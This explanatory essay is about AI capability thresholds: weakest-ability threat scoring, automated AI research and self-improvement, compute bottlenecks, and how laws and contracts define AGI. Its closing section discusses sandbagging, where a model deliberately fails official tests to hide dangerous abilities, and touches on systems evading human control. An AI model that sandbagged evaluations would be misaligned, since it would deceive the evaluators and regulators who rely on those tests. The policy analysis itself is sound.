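These results depend heavily on the lists of needed abilities, and the lists are partly guesswork. Adding an ability to a list can lower a threat's score but never raise it. If an evaluator decided that network intrusion also requires learning from experience, the invented system's score for intrusion would fall from 2.5 to 0.3, and the assessment would no longer show the system's main danger. A developer eager to release a model has an incentive to make the lists long. It would be safer to include an ability only when there is evidence that the threat fails without it.

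Zero Energy provides a little evidence of this kind. The models combined what they learned from different machines, so they had to learn within a run, but a typical run lasted only a day or two. An intrusion that lasted months, against defenders who kept changing the network, might well need the longer-term learning that the invented system lacks. "Network intrusion" therefore covers several threats, each with its own list of required abilities.

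There may also be more than one way to carry out a threat. The invented system scores 0.3 for a campaign for power, assuming the campaign needs all five abilities. But perhaps the system could steal money by hacking and pay people to do the tasks that require learning on the job. If that route needed only software, hacking and persuasion, the system would score 1.2. When there are several routes, the evaluator should score each by the weakest ability it needs and keep the highest score, because an attacker will choose the easiest route.

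Averaging over this uncertainty can hide the danger. If an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the second route would work, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.48, just under the government's line of 0.5. But the true score is either 0.3 or 1.2, so there is a 20% chance that the system is far over the line. The evaluator should tell the government about that chance instead of the average.

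Much of the disagreement about biological threats is about practical laboratory skill. Toner describes her husband, a chemist whose research involves building parts in a machine shop, finding that they don't quite work, and building different ones. In principle an experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, but Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI advising him well without decades of hands-on experience. Other research needs much less improvisation. In some areas of materials science, machines can already mix a compound and measure its properties automatically.

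The same question arises for Pandemic AI, although Toner was not discussing weapons. If making a pathogen takes practical skill that nobody has written down, an AI with encyclopaedic knowledge of biology could still score low on the threat. The AI doesn't need hands if a person does the laboratory work, but it must coach that person through problems it cannot see or touch. The companies' thresholds for helping novices depend largely on this coaching ability. A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model could measure this ability, which a written biology exam can't.

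The abilities an attacker needs also change as defences improve. Attacking a well-run network takes much more stealth than attacking an unwatched one, which takes none. Toner argues that waiting for AI to become good at defence in its own time is risky because progress is uneven and defence could lag. Work on AI that protects networks or detects outbreaks can add to the abilities an attacker needs, which may lower the threat's score even if the dangerous model stays the same.

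When evaluators can safely test a whole attack, they don't need a list of the abilities it requires. AISI never had to decide whether intrusion requires cryptography or planning, because it gave the models the complete task and checked whether they succeeded. It could also learn what the task requires by taking abilities away, for example by erasing a model's notes every hour and seeing whether it still gets in. Nobody can run a full test of a pandemic or a seizure of power, so evaluators have to rely on a list and test each ability separately. Their judgment is therefore least certain for the threats where a mistake would do the most harm.

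## Automating AI research as the threshold

A system that can do AI research might be able to repair its other weaknesses, so its lowest score today would be a poor guide to its abilities a year later. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion rested on this ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI research alongside those for other dangers, such as biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats it lists "develop very quickly".

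### The self-repair argument

Suppose the invented system, which scores 2.5 for software and 0.3 for learning from experience, starts working on its own successor. The argument that it will end up with no weaknesses has four steps, and each can fail:

1. **The system does AI research as well as the company's staff.** It may not, if research needs the ability it lacks. A researcher who learns little from last month's failed experiments will keep repeating them, so people might have to fix the system's learning before it could fix anything else.
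2. **The company runs thousands of copies, and research speeds up.** The gain will be small if people or computer chips still set the pace.
3. **Faster research cures the slow learning.** Developers need a way to measure a weakness before they can train it away, and some cures may need things a computer can't supply, such as years of practice in a chemistry laboratory. Research could raise the mathematics score from 3 to 10 and leave learning at 0.3.
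4. **The repaired system is a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner.** Improvements may also get harder to find, and the difficulty could grow faster than the system's ability.

The last step depends on whether the system's research output grows faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling of its ability. Suppose each doubling of ability also doubles research output, and the first doubling takes six months. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long, and any number of them would fit into two years. Some physical limit would have to end the process. If every doubling needs three times as much research, each takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

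A threshold based on automating AI research is useful even if automation never leads to runaway self-improvement. If it only doubled the speed of research, people preparing for the next model would have half as much time.

### Roles and speed-ups

Companies define this threshold by a role the system can fill, by a measured speed-up in progress, or both. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

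| Threshold | Role | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Replaces all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automation |
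| Google DeepMind | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI |

For OpenAI and Anthropic, a model reaches the threshold by passing either of their two tests. Google sets a separate level for each test and recommends stronger security for models that can fill the role, because someone who stole one could quickly build much more powerful models, given enough computing power. It expects a speed-up to come from the way a company builds models into its working methods, which a thief would not get by stealing the model. At OpenAI's High level the company only has to tighten security, but at Critical it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

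A threshold based on one ability can still depend on the weakest skill within that ability. To replace an entire research staff, a system has to do every task the staff can't drop. If it can't do one of them, some people are still needed. OpenAI's High level is easier to reach because it requires only an assistant, which can leave the hard parts to somebody else.

Job titles can also be applied loosely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the model as the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space. Latent Space's early testers called it a fully capable AI engineer. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 78% on a test of 41 real bugs from the company's research, below its provisional mark for High. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

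The term "superhuman research scientist" is even vaguer. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that current models already have narrow superhuman skills and that OpenAI hasn't explained what more the phrase requires. It also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities but not its capacity for self-improvement. But METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report.

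The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, arranges roles like these into a sequence. It starts with the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, followed by an AI that can do all AI research without people, then one that at least matches top human experts at virtually everything, and finally a superintelligence that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The sequence follows the self-repair argument from one ability to nearly all of them, and the model adds dates.

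The largest assumption is the step from coder to researcher. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, by members of the same group, defined a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition didn't require "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, although the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least as much of it as a typical researcher at a leading company. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, placed the coder, the researcher and superintelligence within months of each other in 2027. The December 2025 model moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A few months afterward, the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved its forecasts earlier.

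### Most of the code, less than double the speed

AI research takes ideas, code, experiments, judgement about what the results mean, and computing power. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into over sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5.

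Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that AI has now automated a major component of this research, because engineers increasingly let it write the tests and check the code, as well as write the code itself. About 80% of Anthropic's code came from AI by mid-2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

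The effect on research as a whole was much smaller. According to Webull's summary of its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

These figures are compatible, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose researchers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI now does 80% of that instantly. They would save 32% of their time and work about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did 90% of all the labour instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to tenfold. If the eightfold increase in code means that coding is eight times as fast, research as a whole would still be less than twice as fast unless coding used to take at least about 57% of the time.

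AI's contributions also seem stronger in execution than in invention. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made one low-level program used in AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. Expert engineers found its strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights that human researchers developed. Muon cut the time for a standard small training run from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

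### Two tests on open research problems

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each project, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

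The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like those of the human authors, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

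Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent and finished with hours to spare. Across dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never accepted the papers and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. More computing power would have done little for agents like these, because they lacked the judgement to see that a line of work had failed and to start again.

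Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the set-up is less likely to explain them. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Even so, the two projects suggest that poor judgement held these agents back more than weak coding or a lack of ideas did. They also give some support to the worry about the first step of the self-repair argument. The agents couldn't change course after bad results, and they drifted from their instructions over six days. This resembles the invented system's weakness at learning, and it kept the agents from producing research that the human authors would accept.

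But a company doesn't have to hand whole projects to agents. If its own researchers choose the questions and decide when to give up, the agents' poor judgement does much less harm, and the combined team can be far faster than the researchers alone. The tests are therefore better evidence that agents fall short of the role thresholds than that they don't speed up research.

### Would scarce computing power stop the loop?

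Even an AI with excellent judgement would need chips to test its ideas, and one side in this dispute expects that need to stop any runaway loop. A laboratory that added a million AI researchers but no chips would mostly have a longer queue for the chips, and the AI researchers would use some of the chips themselves. Small experiments can mislead because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the decisive tests need more computing power as models grow. If labour and computing power were equally important and had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour with the same computing power would only double the output.

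The other side replies that better researchers need fewer experiments. They catch mistakes before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI tests its models on debugging partly because bugs waste computing power. More efficient methods also allow more experiments on the same chips. At Muon's speed, a laboratory could do about 26% more of those small training runs.

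A laboratory can gain only so much by avoiding useless experiments. If 60% of its computing power goes to experiments that teach it nothing, perfect planning would multiply the useful ones by 2.5, but that gain could not be repeated. Better methods have no such obvious limit, but developers may use the computing power they free up to train larger models, and the important experiments would then need as much computing power as before.

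The data so far don't settle whether limited computing power would hold back automated AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one, labour and computing power could readily replace each other, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, they could not. The answer depends on whether experiments that use little computing power can replace those that use a lot. People did nearly all the research in that decade, so the data are a poor guide to what AI researchers could do with such experiments.

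A shortage of chips could prevent an intelligence explosion and still allow a company to cross its threshold. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of research labour when the number of chips is fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and a fivefold speed-up takes 25 times. A laboratory that had automated 90% of its work and reached the resulting tenfold limit on research labour would progress about 3.2 times as fast as before. That would pass Anthropic's test of doubled progress but fail OpenAI's test of a fivefold speed-up.

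Anthropic added a footnote to its policy explaining that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, and the policy counts only progress. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, equal to two normal years.

### A speed-up of what?

A threshold based on a measured speed-up doesn't require deciding which abilities a researcher needs, but it still requires a choice between an average and a weakest component, because someone has to specify what has sped up. Anthropic's test, for example, refers to "aggregate capabilities", which requires a way of aggregating them.

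Suppose all five of the invented system's scores normally rise by 20% a year. AI research then doubles the pace of progress in mathematics, software and hacking, where results are easy to check automatically. Those three scores now rise by 44% a year, while persuasion and learning still rise by 20%.

| Rule for combining the scores | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.85 times |
| Geometric mean | 1.6 times |
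| Harmonic mean | 1.2 times |
| Minimum | None |

The pace of progress has doubled in every technical ability, including the one most likely to be dangerous, yet none of the four rules shows a doubling. An index of only mathematics and coding tests would show one immediately. Using a speed-up as the threshold therefore puts the choice inside the index, where fewer people will notice it. OpenAI's version has the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a new generation of model.

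A real doubling in the pace of progress also takes time to distinguish from ordinary variation, because one large jump could be the start of an acceleration or just an unusually good model. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures for its own aggregate index. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the trend line, the gap that five months of doubled progress would produce. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 above. The commenter took this as a sign that Mythos had not sped up research much, but Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos, so its score is weak evidence either way.

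OpenAI's speed-up test would be met later still. If "several months" means three, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time it can confirm a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI classes this test as a lagging indicator in its framework and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist. Anthropic's test can apply earlier because the company counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

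Such expectations have become harder to justify. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, SiliconANGLE reported, the company's most concrete tests were becoming unable to detect improvements in its models, and it was less confident than before that progress had not doubled. It was more confident that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached neither of Google's levels, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

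The threshold also depends on what caused the speed-up. A company that hires more people and triples its chips will progress faster even without help from AI, and nobody can rerun the year without AI to measure its contribution. Anthropic requires only that automation be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, which is sensible because it might never be possible to prove the cause.

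The most serious gap is that a speed-up depends on how a company uses its model. A developer that left a model capable of brilliant AI research idle, or slowed its own work for safety, would record no acceleration, yet anyone who stole the model could use it at full speed. A role threshold covers this case because it depends on what the system could do. Evaluators can test that before the company puts the model to work, for instance by giving it the central question of an unpublished paper.

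## Writing the threshold into laws, contracts and agreements

A company that finds a flaw in its threshold can reword it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Legislators must vote to reword a law, and a party to a contract needs the other side's consent, so a badly chosen rule for combining abilities can last for years.

### Acting too early and acting too late

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake about an AI system. Acting against a harmless system is a false alarm, and leaving a dangerous one alone is a miss. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, counting only the harm that action would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

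p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. That threshold rises to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

A regulator who follows the 1% rule will often look overcautious. Of 100 systems that each have just over a 1% chance of causing a disaster, about 99 will turn out to be harmless. Their developers will know what the delay cost them, but if the rule does prevent a disaster, nobody will be able to point to it.

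The cost of a false alarm also depends on the action. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A compulsory test costing $10 million is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is at least 0.001%, but a ban that would waste $100 billion if the system were harmless is worthwhile only if the probability is at least about 9%. A single law could sensibly require tests at one level and a ban at a much higher one.

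Laws rarely mention probabilities. They usually list conditions that somebody can check, and joining those conditions with "and" or "or" affects which mistake is more likely. Suppose a law has three conditions, and the test for each detects it 90% of the time when a system meets it and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when the system doesn't. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

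| The law applies if a system meets | Misses a dangerous system that meets all three | Misses a dangerous system that meets only two | False alarm for a harmless system that meets none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ("and") | 27% | 96% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 3% | 18% | 0.7% |
| Any one ("or") | 0.1% | 1% | 14% |

If one system in 100 is dangerous and meets all three conditions, while the rest are harmless and meet none, "any two" has the lowest expected loss whenever a miss is between about 3 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range "and" has the lowest, and above it "or" does. But the middle column matters most for a jagged system. A system that is dangerous despite one weakness almost always escapes a law that joins its conditions with "and", because it actually doesn't meet the definition.

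### Definitions that use "and"

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its preamble describes this as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is close to a weakest-component rule with the highest individual baseline, since the system has to beat the best person at nearly every task. The prohibition would not cover the invented system from the earlier sections, because it scores only 0.3 for learning from experience. Its score of 1.2 for persuasion might not count as "significantly" better than the best human either.

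A ban on developing superintelligence can apply before any system meets the definition. If a company says it is trying to build superintelligence, the weaknesses of its current model are no defence, because the ban covers the attempt. The ban would be harder to enforce against a company that described the same research as work on a better office assistant.

The Statement also uses "and" in the conditions for lifting the prohibition. It requires broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in a draft U.S. Senate bill (2026) to halt the construction of AI data centres. This "and" strengthens the ban, because it stays in place if either condition is unmet, while the "and" in the definition weakens it, because failing one task can keep a system out. The Statement is a petition with no legal force. By July 2026 it had more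 than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, has a more detailed definition. Artificial superintelligence is AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of" three characteristics:

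- It can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can enable a device or software to potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

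The "and" joining the three characteristics means a system must have all of them, but some of the wording is loose. "Potentially" and "plausibly" make the third fairly easy to meet. The second requires a system only to match humans, and only in "most" domains, so it is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence. The phrase about enabling a device or software suggests that an evaluator should score the model together with its tools.

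Whether the invented system qualifies depends on how "including" is read. If learning is just one of the domains to count, the system meets the second characteristic with four components out of five. If the system has to match humans at learning specifically, it fails against a top expert but may pass against a typical adult, and the bill doesn't specify which humans to use. Slow learning could also disqualify the system under the first characteristic, because the system might not stay effective for long in an unfamiliar environment.

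Hardly anything in the bill depends on the answer. Its duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever those systems can do. These developers must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over materials that can include the code, training data and weights. The fine for refusing, or for deploying a system without complying, is at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence only guides what the programme studies and what options it prepares for Congress, which could include nationalisation. The developer of a large system would therefore have the same duties even if one component lagged, and a system that met all three conditions would avoid the tests if it took only 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

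The bill has not become law. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists it as a proposal. As of June 2026, the latest action on the bill was its referral to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different set of three properties in *Keep the Future Human*: intelligence, generality and autonomy. He argues that systems combining high levels of all three "must not be built" until people can guarantee that they are secure. *Keep the Future Human* calls systems that lack this combination Tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement.

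The proposal deliberately joins its criteria with "and" because Aguirre's main concern is AI that replaces people, which a narrow or closely supervised system is much less likely to do. In the terms of the earlier threat model, the proposal lists the abilities needed for one threat and judges a system by the lowest of them. A specialist hacking system would fall outside the overlap because it lacks generality, so a government would need other rules for it.

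Weak autonomy is a less dependable limit on a system than weakness in either of the other two properties. A chatbot becomes an agent when somebody puts it in a loop that lets it run commands and read the results, which takes little work compared with training the model. In AISI's hacking test, GPT-6 Astra typically worked for more than a day without human help. Adding one piece of ordinary software may therefore be enough to put a highly intelligent and general but non-autonomous system in Aguirre's prohibited category.

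### A definition that uses "or"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways and covers any system that meets either definition. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the first as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is being capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

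The invented system would fall under the ban. It is better than a top expert at four of its five components, so it meets the first definition despite its slow learning, and a system that didn't would still be banned if it met the second. Such a broad ban carries a high risk of false alarms. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's text covers systems that beat human performance in "most" domains or tasks, which is a stricter test than the summary's "broad range". A model could match people at 100 kinds of task, surely a broad range, while failing at 200 others.

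Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best models of 2026 are already illegal. OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" would make that argument harder to rebut. The decision rule suggests reserving such a severe penalty for systems with a fairly high probability of danger, and success across a broad range of tasks doesn't by itself establish that probability.

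The second definition fits the danger much better, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, and a law that applied only after a demonstration would come too late to enforce. The sponsors partly address this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Evaluators can test for these, but deception is a very low bar, since a model that can bluff at poker can deceive a human.

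Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Even so, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a more measured approach. Neither this bill nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

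### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to make a business contract depend on AGI. Their 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it uses the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

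Under this definition, a lagging component matters only for the work it blocks. If slow learning kept the invented system from outperforming people at 40% of economically valuable work, the system would still be AGI, but at 60% it wouldn't. Neither company could measure that share with any confidence, and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from denying it for as long as possible.

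The companies later changed the test. A 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This replaced a list of tasks with an outcome, but profit is a poor measure of ability. A system that could do every job might earn little if competitors gave away an equally good one, while a popular but narrow product might earn $100 billion. The test also depended on whether the systems were able to generate the profit, so the two sides could still have disagreed before any money arrived.

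In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They also reduced how much depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever was earlier. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until verification. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would face limits on computing power, set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

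The AGI clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Willison concludes from the quoted phrase that the clause has ended, and Greg Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract supports this reading.

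The two companies first used a definition of ability, then a profit test, then a panel, and finally dates. A date suits a commercial contract because nobody can dispute whether 2030 has arrived. It would be a poor safety threshold, since a dangerous system could arrive years before or long after it.

### Counting computing operations

A law can avoid scoring abilities by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer performs to train a model. For a typical language model this is roughly

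training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of words or word pieces in the training data

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion word pieces takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The number doesn't depend on how well the finished model learns, so being weak in one ability would not exempt a model from a threshold set in operations.

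| Text | Operations | What crossing the line triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | A ban | A proposal; no government has adopted it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Law; the duties have applied since August 2025 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | A pause until a new federal department is fully staffed and has set rules | Not passed |
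| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | Compulsory testing | Not passed |

The EU's threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose the "systemic risk" the law covers, and the European Commission can add models below it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe has no check before release, so crossing the threshold doesn't stop a model from being released. The American review that OpenAI cited for Astra was voluntary.

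The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, proposes the strictest limits. Its draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the draft would ban training a new model with even a tenth of that compute.

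Together, the four texts put a ban at the lowest threshold and testing at the highest, the reverse of the order that the decision rule suggests for a single regulator. The disagreement is mainly about how large the danger is. Someone who thinks the next large model has a 10% chance of killing everyone will accept many false alarms, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million may want only some tests.

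Compute is a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's compute threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss systems as capable as those it once covered. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The institute's draft goes further and would restrict research into more efficient training.

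Training compute also doesn't measure how a model is used after training. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate without adding to the model's training total. A developer might also use 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then train a small one on its answers with 10²⁴. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't specify whether the large model's operations count towards the small one's total. If they don't, a company could keep the large model in-house and sell the small one without testing it under the programme.

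A compute threshold also produces false alarms. A company can waste 10²⁶ operations on a badly designed model that does nothing well, and a narrow scientific model can cross the same threshold without being able to hack or persuade anyone. These false alarms matter less when crossing the threshold leads only to a test. That is a good reason to use compute to decide which systems to test, and the test results to decide what to do about them.

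### Staying under the line on purpose

A definition that requires every ability to reach the threshold gives developers a reason to leave one ability weak. The developer of the invented system could hold its learning score at 0.3 by selling it without a long-term memory. Another company could then sell the memory separately, and the system would meet the definition only after a customer installed the add-on.

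A developer that keeps a weakness to stay below the threshold would lose the least money by choosing one that customers don't care about. Few businesses would pay less for a model that can't judge rhythm, one of the skills in the ten-ability test. The phrase "essentially all" gives some protection against this, because one trivial failure presumably doesn't count, but a developer could still argue in court about how many failures are too many.

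The words "can easily be modified to exhibit", which appear in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and in the summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, are a better protection. Under this wording, a system's score after a modest repair matters more than its official score. "Easily" needs a number, though. A regulator could define it as any change that costs less than 1% of the original training, and let evaluators spend up to that amount on improving the weakest ability before scoring it. If the invented system's learning rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the weakness would no longer exempt it, and the evaluators wouldn't have to prove that the developer left it in deliberately. They would need access to the model's weights, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows the energy secretary to demand.

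A law that lists dangerous abilities and joins them with "or" creates different incentives. To stay outside it, a developer has to keep every listed ability below its limit, which is what the law is meant to achieve. But the developer could instead train the model to fail the official tests while leaving the abilities intact, so evaluators would again have to try to elicit them.

A developer can stay under a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations by training a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴, giving up 1% of the compute and probably almost none of the ability. The Commission's power to add smaller models helps prevent this if officials notice the model in time. Duties that increase gradually with compute would also reduce the incentive to stop just below a threshold.

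A model may deliberately score low on a test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists "scheming behavior", which includes an AI system hiding its true capabilities, among the incidents that its testing programme would study. A model could avoid being labelled superintelligent by deliberately failing a single test if the rule requires every ability to pass, but it would have to hide all its dangerous abilities in every test if any one of them can trigger the rule.
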